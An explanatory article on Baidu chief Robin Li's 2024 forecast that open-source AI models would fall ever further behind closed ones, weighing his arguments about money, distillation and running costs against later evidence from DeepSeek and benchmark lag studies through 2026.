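# Robin Li's claim that open-source AI models will fall ever further behind

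## What did Robin Li say about open-source models in 2024?

Robin Li (Li Yanhong in Chinese) is the co-founder, chairman and chief executive of Baidu, the Beijing company that runs China's leading search engine. In several speeches between April and September 2024, he argued that open-source AI models, which anyone can download, were weaker and more expensive to run than models their makers keep private, and that they would fall further and further behind. Li had a commercial interest in this claim because Baidu sold access to its own private model, Ernie. Within months, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek cast doubt on the forecast by releasing R1, a downloadable model that Fortune (2025) described as comparable in performance to the world's best chatbots, at a fraction of the development cost. In June 2025, Baidu began to offer Ernie models for download too.

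Li founded Baidu with Eric Xu in 2000. He owns about 18% of the shares but controls 59% of the votes, so what he says about open models is more or less company policy.

Baidu was early to respond to ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. It opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to invited testers on 16 March 2023 and to the public that August. In October 2023 Li presented Ernie 4.0, a new version of the underlying model, and claimed that it had caught up with GPT-4, OpenAI's advanced model at the time (Fortune, 2023). Baidu said the chatbot then had 45 million users. The company claimed more than 100 million by the end of the year (Fortune, 2025) and more than 200 million by mid-April 2024, according to *Ernie Bot helps Baidu double down on AI push* (Fan and Wang, 2024).

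### Open and closed models

A language model produces text by calculating with billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that it learns during training. Running the finished model to get answers is a separate step called inference, which uses computing time for every question.

Other people can download an open model's weights, run the model on their own machines, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. A closed model stays on its owner's machines, and outsiders can use it only through the owner's products or a paid interface. Li and the press call open models "open-source", and Li prefers the term "commercial model" for closed ones.

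"Open-source" is a software term that fits AI models badly. An open-source program such as the Linux operating system comes as source code, instructions that people wrote and other people can read. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can correct it and send back the fix for everyone to use. A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Reading them does not explain why the model answers as it does, and nobody can rebuild the model from them without the training data and code, which the owners often withhold.

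Zheng and Li (2025), in *Discussion on open-source and closed-source technology models in era of artificial intelligence* (this Li is Li Jiatong, of the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences), therefore divide the field further. They count a model as fully open if its makers publish the code, training data and weights, as with BERT, an older Google language model. They count it as partly open if the makers publish the code and weights but withhold the data, as with Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta, Facebook's owner. Llama's terms also differed from those of ordinary free software. Confino (2023), in *Building AI models is an 'enormous waste of social resources'*, pointed out that a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed a special licence for Llama 2. *Open-Source AI* (2025), a report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, lists the definition of open source among the questions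 still in dispute.

In three of his four speeches in 2024, Robin Li said that open-source models differ from open-source software such as Linux, and he was right on that narrow point. But a downloaded model such as Llama is still quite useful, because people can fine-tune it to change how it behaves without understanding any of its weights.

In April 2024 GPT-4 and Ernie 4.0 were both closed, and the best-known open family was Llama. In China, the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba had published many of its Qwen models, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-72B, and hoped that developers who used them would rent its cloud services. Baidu had considered doing the same and decided against it. *Robin Li does not open-source Wenxin Yiyan*, a post by tidb狂热爱好者 on a database company's forum, relays a Chinese news report of 12 April in which Li recalls an intense internal argument when Ernie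 first came out. Baidu's leaders expected the market to have several open models anyway, and Li said that one more from Baidu would not make much difference. The post is a machine translation of a second-hand account, so its wording is unreliable, but the reasoning fits what Li said elsewhere. Confino reports that in November 2023 Li called the constant rebuilding of large models "an enormous waste of social resources" and wanted developers to build applications on a small number of them. Baidu intended to own one of those models.

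### The speeches

In the first of his 2024 statements, on 11 April, Li told Baidu staff that the best general-purpose models in China and the United States were all closed, and that open models were often small and unproven at scale. He also denied that open models benefit from many contributors as Linux does. Outsiders are invited to contribute to Llama, he said, but "the main developer is Meta". The business news service Yicai reported his remarks the next day in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* (Liu, 2024).

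Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed* reproduces the Chinese headline, which contains the phrase 大模型开源意义不大, roughly "there is little point in making large models open-source". TechNode rendered Li's view as open models "make little sense", which is slightly harsher. Sina Technology also reports Li saying that closed models would "continue to lead" in ability, and not just for the moment. This is a weaker claim than a forecast that their lead would grow.

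Li made the stronger version of the claim five days later, on 16 April, in his keynote at Create, Baidu's yearly developer conference. AIwire's *Baidu Create 2024* (2024) had announced the venue, a convention centre in Shenzhen, at the start of the month. People usually quote his forecast in Chinese as 开源模型会越来越落后, "open-source models will fall further and further behind", and usually place it in this speech. Pandaily's *Baidu CEO Robin Li* (2024), an English news report dated the day of the keynote, supports them by quoting Li as saying that "open-source models will increasingly lag behind". The setting and meaning are clear, but the exact Chinese wording remains a little uncertain because the report is not a transcript.

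Li based his claim that open models would lag more and more on a comparison of small models. Baidu had a large flagship model, Ernie 4.0, and a set of lightweight models with names like Speed, Lite and Tiny. One common way to derive a small model from a large one is distillation, which means training the small one on the large one's outputs. According to Pandaily, Li said that the small models Baidu derived from Ernie 4.0 did much better than open models of the same size, and cost noticeably less than open models that performed equally well.

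Even if Baidu's small models beat open ones in April 2024, that alone does not show that the gap will widen. Pandaily's report includes no test scores for the comparison. Li needed further premises about money, chips and users to predict a widening gap, and he supplied most of them in other speeches.

By June, Li was known for this forecast. Caixin's *In Depth* (2024), an article on the Chinese debate, summarised his view as being that closed models would gain "an expanding edge in capabilities" as the technology advanced. It also reported that Zhou Hongyi, the head of the security company 360, had called claims that open models were inferior "nonsense".

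Li returned to the subject on 4 July at the main forum of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024) reports his complaint that people confuse opening a model with opening code. Whoever downloads a model, he said, gets only "a bunch of parameters" and must still fine-tune it and make it safe to use. He said open models are less able than closed ones with the same number of parameters, so they have to be bigger to catch up, which makes them slower and more expensive to run. Liu (2024), in *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*, reports the same argument, along with Li's concession that open models are valuable for research and teaching.

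Li's position in Shanghai was milder than the one he took in Shenzhen. He described how open models could catch up, though with a trade-off, and neither report of the Shanghai speech contains a prediction that the gap would widen.

A much ruder phrase, dated to July 2024, is also attributed to Li. In April 2025 TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless* said he had described open-source models as an "intellectual tax". This presumably translates 智商税, "IQ tax", Chinese slang for money that people waste because they know no better. It is safer not to treat the phrase as Li's own wording, since neither of the two reports from the day of the Shanghai speech includes it and TMTPost was writing nine months later.

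Li made the last of the statements internally again, in a question-and-answer session with Baidu employees that Sina Technology published on 11 September. Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024) carried it in English. The session is the best record of what Li thought that year because it gives his answers at length.

An employee asked whether any barriers remained between large models, and Li said they did. He said that every new model scores close to GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, on tests, but that developers tune their models to the tests and large differences show up in real use. He predicted that "the difference between different models will not become smaller, it will become larger."

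Sun (2024), in *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S. Unlikely*, also for TMTPost, took this as a prediction that Chinese models would fall further behind OpenAI's. That reading is understandable because OpenAI is the only rival developer Li names in that answer, but he doesn't mention China or the United States. He is talking about models in general, and about which companies can keep investing for years or even more than a decade.

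Li was also not talking specifically about open models, which came up in the next question, when an employee asked whether they were narrowing the gap and would destroy the business of closed-model companies. Li called the two questions closely related, then answered the second almost entirely in terms of efficiency. He said a company that sells a commercial model spreads its costs over many customers, while someone who runs an open model has to keep the chips busy alone. In business, where efficiency and low cost are decisive, he said, "open-source models have no advantage". People sometimes cite the September transcript for the forecast about open models, but it supports that forecast only if one combines the two answers. The sources for the explicit forecast are the Shenzhen keynote and Caixin's paraphrase.

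In the same session, Li said a company that could always stay even six months ahead of its competitors would win, and might take 70% of the market. If that is right, Baidu's business only needed open models to stay a little behind permanently, not to fall further and further behind.

Li's argument about cost relies on figures for Ernie's use, which these reports give inconsistently. Sina Technology reported from Shanghai that, according to Li, daily calls to Ernie (requests that the model answers) had risen from 200 million to more than 500 million in two months. Liu gave the figure as 500 million daily users, which is hard to reconcile with the chatbot's total of 200 million users that April. The English transcript from September gives 6 billion calls a day, which would be a twelvefold rise in about two months. This is more likely a mistake for 600 million, since Chinese uses units of a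 hundred million for large numbers.

### Four claims in one

Quotations of Li tend to run several assertions together. They are worth separating, because each could be true while others are false.

1. Open models are behind closed ones now. Li said this in April 2024 of the best models in China and the United States. It is a statement about that moment, and test scores from the time can largely settle it, subject to his own warning about developers who tune for the tests.

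2. The gap will grow. This is the forecast proper. One way to measure it is the lag: the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and the first open model matching it. If closed models stayed exactly six months ahead for ever, Li's April remark to his staff that they would "continue to lead" would be correct, and his line from the keynote would be wrong.

3. At equal size, open models are weaker. Size here means the number of parameters. Outsiders have trouble checking this, because the owners of closed models seldom publish the number. Zheng and Li note that OpenAI kept the detailed architecture of GPT-4 to itself. Baidu could compare its own small models with open ones, but a customer had to take the result largely on trust.

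4. At equal quality, open models cost more to run. Li drew this partly from their supposed weakness at equal size, since a model that needs more parameters to do the same work needs more computing for each answer. He also drew it from the waste when a single user's chips stand idle, and that argument would hold even for an open model as good as any closed one.

Li's claim about running costs mattered most to Baidu's customers, and it does not depend on his forecast that open models will fall further behind. Open models could match closed ones in ability and still be poor value for a small firm with only a few questions a day. They could also be a year behind the best closed model but cheaper for routine work.

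## Why did he expect open models to fall behind, and who disagreed?

Li gave five main reasons in these speeches. Most of them, if true, would leave open models worse or more expensive by a fixed amount. For the gap to keep growing, closed models have to keep improving faster than open ones, and only Li's arguments about shared repairs and money give a reason to expect that.

### Nobody can patch the weights

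Li's first reason was that outsiders can't improve an open model the way they can repair Linux. He said in Shanghai that even someone with a model's code doesn't know how much data the owner trained it on, or in what proportions. An open model therefore improves only when its owner retrains it, and the owner gets no free help in return for giving it away.

Much of what makes a model cheap and useful comes from methods and software that outsiders can improve, though Li is right that no one sends Meta corrected weights. DeepSeek published several of the programs it uses to run its models, including one that moves data between chips and one that spreads the work evenly among them. The developers of SGLang, a free program for running language models, built these into their own software. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports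 coming within about 6% of DeepSeek's own speed at reading prompts and about 7% at writing answers. The team then published its code too.

Something similar happened after DeepSeek released its later open model V4 in April 2026. V4 ran badly at first on chips from AMD, Nvidia's rival. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that AMD's engineers had made it more than 100 times faster by the 26th day. A good part of that gain was repair work, given the poor start. Still, engineers at one company were fixing what another company had given away, which is roughly how Linux works.

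Zheng and Li also describe start-ups and universities adapting Llama and DeepSeek's models for handling legal documents, diagnosing disease and predicting protein structures. These adaptations help the people who use them, but a better legal model does not automatically improve the next Llama. Closed companies can also read the methods that open ones publish, so sharing helps open developers keep up without giving them an advantage over closed ones.

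### Money, chips and talent

Li told his staff in April 2024 that "being closed source allows us to make money" and that only money attracts computing power and talent (TechNode, 2024). This is his best argument for a growing gap, because it describes a loop in which a closed model earns revenue, the revenue pays for chips and researchers, they build a better model, and the better model earns more. Zheng and Li describe a second loop, which they call a data flywheel, in which a closed company uses the data and user feedback it controls to improve its model.

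The word "only" weakens Li's argument, because the developer of an open model needs a lot of money but does not have to earn it by selling the model. Alibaba gives away Qwen and hopes to rent out the computers that run it. Zheng and Li describe a similar case at Huawei, where shipments of Ascend chips surged after the company opened MindSpore, its software for building AI models. Investors or an older business can also pay, and Baidu itself had a search engine for more than twenty years before Ernie earned anything.

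Zheng and Li cite a January 2025 *Nature* article for the claim that good open models attract more and more of the best talent. The data flywheel does not require secret weights either. DeepSeek runs a website, an app and a paid service for its open models, so it can learn from its users much as Baidu can. Zheng and Li expect the loop to weaken over time. They think closed companies tend to innovate more slowly once they have built their barriers, and that pressure from open developers then forces them to open part of their technology.

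None of this proves that open developers can raise as much money as closed ones. Zheng and Li concede that it is hard to profit from something one gives away. Alibaba's plan works only if developers who download Qwen rent Alibaba's computers rather than another company's. Robin Li was wrong to say that only developers of closed models can pay for chips and talent, but he may have been right that they can pay for more.

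### Small models from a large one

Li claimed in Shenzhen that Baidu's small models beat open ones of the same size, which depended on Baidu having Ernie 4.0 to distil. Small models mattered to Baidu because most questions are easy. Baidu Tech Salon's *How Baidu’s AI Tools Turn Everyone Into a Developer*, a summary of the keynote, describes a system that sent simple requests, such as weather questions, to small models and kept Ernie 4.0 for complicated ones, such as planning a trip. Baidu claimed that this doubled the speed and cut the cost by 99% compared with using Ernie 4.0 for everything.

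In Shanghai, Li gave the example of Baidu's tool for writing web fiction, which had moved from an open model to a lightweight one and then to Ernie 4.0. He said that far more of the text was now usable, but Sina Technology reports no figures. Ernie 4.0 was also Baidu's largest model, so the improvement may have come from its size.

The benefit of distillation comes from having a strong flagship, whether or not its weights are secret. If someone releases a strong open flagship, its owner can distil it, and so can anyone else with enough chips to run it and collect its answers. Li's argument fairly described the market in April 2024, when by his account the best models were all closed. But it can't show that open models will stay behind, because it depends on the assumption that open flagships will stay behind.

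### Fine-tuned copies grow old

In Shanghai, Li also warned that companies modifying an open model for their own needs end up with what he called a standalone model, which misses later upgrades to the original and cannot share computing power with other users.

More than two years later, at the Baidu World event in Beijing on 12 November 2026, he described Baidu's own experience with open models. *李彦宏对话杨元庆* (任, 2026) gives the fullest account. When Ernie first came out, many Baidu engineers wanted to train large models themselves. They fine-tuned open models on examples from their own part of the business and put them to work, and at first the results seemed good. Then the base model advanced and the engineers' versions fell behind. *李彦宏：AI变革时代百度踩过这些坑* (第一财经, 2026) has the same story and adds that they fell behind quickly. Baidu responded by forbidding its business departments to train models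 and leaving the job to a specialist team.

Li told this story as a lesson about management. His next example was AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Every department wanted to build its own, which scattered Baidu's resources, and the company began holding monthly meetings to make departments do fewer things. So it would be a stretch to read the first story as a new attack on open models, but it does show that his warning in Shanghai probably came from experience.

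The fault, though, is mostly in fine-tuning rather than openness. At the Shenzhen keynote, Baidu was promoting ModelBuilder, a service that let customers fine-tune Ernie Speed, one of its own closed models, for jobs such as grading essays. Each customer's fine-tuned model was a modified copy of one version of Ernie Speed. When Baidu trained a better version, the customer would have to repeat the fine-tuning to benefit, just as Baidu's engineers would have had to repeat theirs on a newer open model. Li doesn't say in either account whether the upgraded model was Ernie or an open one.

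Customers who use an unmodified model through someone else's service get upgrades without effort, whether the model is open or closed. When DeepSeek retired two old model names from its paid service in July 2026, it mapped them to its newer V4 Flash, according to ChangeRadar's *DeepSeek* (2026). But an automatic upgrade can break a product that worked with the old model. A company with its own copy of the weights can keep the old version for as long as it likes.

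### Idle chips

Li made his strongest argument about cost in September, when he spoke about sharing chips among many customers. Free software like Linux was cheap because the people installing it had already paid for their computers. With a large model, the main expense is running it, and a free download doesn't cover the chips needed for that. Li claimed that every version of Ernie had a utilisation above 90%, meaning its chips were doing useful work over 90% of the available time. He asked how many people would be using a model that a company had installed for itself.

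An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows why this matters. Suppose that a chip costs $2 an hour and can produce 1 million tokens (words or word fragments) an hour at full load. Then:

cost per million tokens = $2 ÷ utilisation

A million tokens cost about $2.22 at 90% utilisation and about $22.22 at 9%, so an owner with few users pays ten times as much per token to run the same model on the same chip.

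The problem is worse for models built as a mixture of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. This weakens Li's claim in Shanghai that a larger model must be slower and more expensive, because the amount of calculation depends on the parameters in use. But the chips also have to fetch those parameters from memory, and different users' questions need different ones. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), from the German company Aleph Alpha, explains that such a model therefore needs many more simultaneous users than an ordinary one before it becomes cheap to run.

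DeepSeek solves this by using many chips, in groups of 32 to read prompts and groups of 144 to write answers, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2025). At $2 per chip per hour, one group of each would cost about $8,400 a day, even when idle. A smaller company can use fewer chips, but less efficiently. In the SGLang test, groups of 16 chips produced about a fifth as much output per chip as a group of 72, though better software accounts for some of the difference.

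So Li was right about a single company that hosts a model to answer only a few questions, but he was wrong to treat "open" and "self-hosted" as the same thing. A hosting company can run an open model on its chips and sell access to thousands of customers, as Baidu does with Ernie.

DeepSeek's own service is an example. On 1 March 2025 it published its costs for 24 hours at the end of February. It had used an average of about 227 machines, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that came to $87,072. Its models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens. Even if the whole cost is assigned to output, a million output tokens cost about 52 cents.

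At the price of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, all this use would in theory have brought in $562,027, a profit of 545% on the cost. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* quotes the company's admission that its real revenue was "substantially lower". V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers paid less at night. The cost covers only the rent of the chips that answered questions, not training or salaries. But DeepSeek also kept chips from sitting idle by moving some of the machines to research and training when demand fell at night.

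DeepSeek wrote both the model and the software, so perhaps others could not run the model as cheaply. The SGLang developers tested this on 96 rented Nvidia H100 chips and achieved a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of what DeepSeek charged. That figure assumes full load, which the developers created artificially, and real customers don't keep the chips that busy. Under otherwise the same assumptions, a company's cost would match DeepSeek's price at roughly 20% utilisation. At 9%, its cost would be about $2.20, twice what DeepSeek charged, so it would be cheaper to buy from DeepSeek.

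By 2026, many companies were selling access to open models that they hosted. On 11 October, ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0423 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 19 companies that sold access to V4 Pro, the larger version of V4. ModelIndex.ai's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 31 for V4.1 Flash, a newer model that DeepSeek had released four weeks earlier.

Baidu, one of the 19 companies, charged $0.171 per million input tokens and $0.341 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, and none of the others charged less for output. ChangeRadar recorded DeepSeek's own prices in late August as $0.435 and $0.87, so Baidu was selling DeepSeek's model for about 40% of what DeepSeek had charged six weeks before. This is strong evidence against Li's claim that open models cannot use computing power efficiently. The prices also give some support to his argument about money, since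 DeepSeek paid for the training and Baidu collects the payments from customers.

Prices are only a rough guide to costs, because they fluctuate and a host may sell at a loss to win business. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, V4 Pro cost $0.89 for input and $1.51 for output on 29 November 2026, after 47 price changes in 91 days, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts R1 0528 input price, raises V4 Pro input price* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the price of V4.1 Flash had fallen by 83% overnight, to about $0.05 for input and $0.20 for output, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises R1 0528 prices, cuts V4.1 Flash prices* (2026).

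Hosts may also be selling slightly different versions of the same model. Some round the weights more coarsely, which saves memory but can make the answers worse. Li complained at Baidu World that the same model's price and quality varied between sellers. Baidu responded with a marketplace called 词元所 (roughly "token exchange"), which pools demand for other companies' models and tests and rates the suppliers. A month after it opened, it was handling more than 700 billion tokens a day, according to 新华网's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026).

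### The reception in 2024

Zhou Hongyi of 360 made his "nonsense" remark at the Harvard College China Forum in April 2024, and many people took it as an answer to Li, according to Caixin's *China Debates Pros and Cons of Open-Source AI Models* (2024). Zhou also had an interest in the matter, because 360 was adding language models to its products, and companies that build on models benefit when good ones are free.

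An AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's article gives further details of the debate, which are plausible but less reliable than Caixin's own reporting. Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, defended openness as a way to build a community of developers around Alibaba. Its ModelScope site offered more than 4,000 models and had 4.4 million developers. Alibaba gave them free computing power, which fits its hope of selling them more later.

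The summary also describes two users of open models. Liu Ming, a designer in Zhejiang province, found closed models too expensive and too risky for his work. He settled on Alibaba's Qwen-72B, running on Nvidia chips, and judged it as accurate as closed models. Xue Dong, an associate professor at East China University of Science and Technology, led a team that built MindChat, a chatbot for psychological support. The team chose open models after considering the cost of closed ones and data privacy.

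Li's calculation about idle chips leaves out privacy, which is a reason to run an open model on one's own chips. People tell a counselling chatbot things that its makers may not want to send to Baidu. A clinic or a bank might accept chips that stand idle most of the day to keep its records in the building. A shared hosting service doesn't solve this problem, because the data still goes to another company.

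Li had fewer public supporters, at least among people who weren't selling closed models. One was tidb狂热爱好者, the forum user who had relayed Li's reasons for keeping Ernie closed. He began by attacking Baidu for the decision, but later in the same discussion he wrote that "Mr. Li is right", arguing that open software takes away customers who used to pay. Another user replied that nobody would pay for a commercial model if an open one met their needs. Both users thought that good enough open models would take customers from closed ones. If open models are that good, Li had a sound business reason to keep Ernie closed, but little reason to call them inferior.

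## Have open models fallen further behind since 2024, and why does it matter for regulation?

Open models have not fallen steadily further behind when the lag is measured in months. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Most estimates from 2026 are between three and eight months, depending on the test. But AI also improves faster than it did in 2024, so a lag of a few months can now represent a larger difference in ability.

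### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, less than four months after Li's question-and-answer session. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares the model with two closed ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 22 measures from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. V3 scored best on 15. It solved 90.2% of one set of maths problems, against 78.3% for Claude and 74.6% for GPT-4o. Claude was better than V3 at repairing real software, and GPT-4o was better at recalling facts.

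DeepSeek put V3's training cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covers only rent, so it excludes salaries, and it also leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. The number of hours is believable, because *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and arrives at about 2.5 million. So $5.6 million is a fair price for one training run, but a company would need to spend much more before it could start that run.

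R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek's researchers had V3's base model make 16 attempts at each of a set of problems whose answers a computer could check. They then adjusted the model's weights so that attempts scoring above the group's average became more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this alone raised an early version's score on AIME 2024, an American school maths contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Training R1 from V3's base model cost another $294,000.

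The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the contest, against 79.2% for OpenAI's closed reasoning model o1, and the two were nearly level at competitive programming. o1 had a small lead on graduate-level science questions and a large one on short factual questions (47.0% to 30.1%). DeepSeek used OpenAI's own scores for o1 because it had trouble accessing the model from China. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, so R1 was about four months behind it.

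DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, which made Li's April remark about small, unproven open models out of date. V3 and R1 are also evidence against his claim that only closed models attract enough money, since the hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek.

DeepSeek then undercut Li's argument about small models by distilling R1, its open flagship, into smaller models from other companies. It fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by an earlier version of R1. Guo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models reasoned better than the standard versions.

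DeepSeek matching o1 once does not settle the forecast, though, because it was following a path that OpenAI had already shown to work. V3's training text came from the web and included many answers written by OpenAI's models, which Guo and colleagues concede may have passed on some ability indirectly. Developers who learn from closed models this way can follow closely but may find it hard to take the lead. Comparing R1 with o1 also cannot test Li's claim about models of equal size, because o1's size is secret.

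### The lag from 2024 to late 2026

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* compares open and closed models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. The best closed model led the best open one by about 8% in January 2024 and by 1.7% in February 2025. The gap shrank over most of the year in which Li predicted that it would grow.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. In October 2025, Epoch found that open models trailed by an average of three months, or about 7 points on the index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated Epoch's estimate in May 2026 to four months, or 8 points.

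That is a small move in the direction Li predicted, and it may be noise. Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. But Epoch AI's margin of error runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the 158.2 of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's new closed model that month. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the difference had fallen to five points by 1 September. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, is not neutral about openness, but the scores are Epoch's.

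Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, publishes a rival index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used it to calculate each open model's lag. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, lagged by 3.4 months.

In the same month, the AI vendor Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) drew a straight line through the lags on this index, which reached zero on that date. The piece is partly a joke about such lines, because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at about five months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), published on 3 December, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

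Government testers have generally found longer lags. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the values that best fit the results and looks for the date when an American model first had the same ability. Using this method, CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, level with GPT-5, about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates GLM-5.2 as level with GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

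The lag also varies by ability. On hacking tasks, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the newer GLM-5.3 was at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range in October 2026. On a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, open models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

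None of these series shows the lag growing year after year.

### Tuning for the test

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro supports Li's warning about developers who tune for the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as closed models two months older. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that are not public. V4 Pro scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96%. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%.

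A badly configured copy of V4 Pro could produce the same pattern, but CAISI ruled this out by reproducing one of DeepSeek's own scores. Z.ai also rated GLM-5.2 higher than CAISI did, placing its coding ability between those of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the same private test.

Closed developers also tune their models for tests, so tuning makes test scores understate the gap only if open developers do it more. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models are more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. That fits CAISI's results, though "generally useful" is hard to measure.

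Judged by practical use, open models have still gained ground. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but they judge GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic so much money. The claim about R1 must be an exaggeration, given how heavily people used DeepSeek's service.

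### China is not another word for open

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, while Li compared closed models with open ones. The two comparisons overlap because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, and headlines tend to merge them. The Decoder covered CAISI's result for V4 Pro, a single open model, under the headline *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

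If Chinese open models trail American closed ones, the cause could be openness or Chinese companies' smaller supply of advanced chips. Comparing models from the same country helps separate the two. Alibaba offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through a paid interface in March 2026, and it scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index. Three weeks later the open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but these scores give no sign that the closed model was ahead.

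In August 2025, OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before its closed model, GPT-5. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0. OpenAI had the money, chips and staff to make a better open model, but it kept its best model closed. So part of the worldwide gap comes from what the richest developers choose to release, and those choices could change.

### How much ability is in a month?

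A lag in months does not show how much better the closed models are while the open ones catch up. If ability doubles every *d* months and open models are *L* months behind, then

closed ability ÷ open ability = 2^(L/d)

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 METR found that this length had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

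| Lag | Ratio if ability doubles every 7 months | Ratio if ability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 |

With a constant six-month lag, a closed model's lead would therefore have grown from 1.8 times the task length to 3.2 times. To keep the ratio at 1.8, open models would have had to halve their lag to about three months. Raschka's figure of 93 days is just short enough for that, but CAISI's estimates are too long.

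Mozilla fitted curves to METR's data and reported that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months, with a ratio of 1.74. The formula gives the same ratio using Mozilla's estimate that closed models double every 5.5 months. Mozilla found that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months, and at those rates they would catch up in about 11 months. But if closed models now double every 3.6 months and open ones still take 3.9, the gap is slowly widening again. These fits cover different periods and few models, so they can't settle whether the gap is closing or widening.

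The ratio also matters less to some users than to others. Mozilla argues that open and closed models can both handle tasks of under eight hours. A customer with only short tasks gains little when the best closed model advances from twelve-hour tasks to twenty-four-hour ones.

### Chips, distillation and money

Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more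 if it loses this access entirely.

Longer intervals between releases would increase the lag even if each new model were as close to closed models at release as before. After its release, an open model falls one day further behind every day that closed models keep improving. Going from six months to twelve between releases would add three months to Moonshot's average lag and six months to its lag just before a release. Other open developers might release models in the meantime, but many of them are Chinese and need the same chips.

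Open developers could also lose access to closed models' answers, which they can use to train their own models through distillation. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes a test of distillation on an older DeepSeek model, V2.5. Adding examples derived from R1, another DeepSeek model, raised V2.5's score on a maths test from 74.6% to 83.2%, though its answers became about twice as long. A closed model could also supply such examples until its owner blocked the practice.

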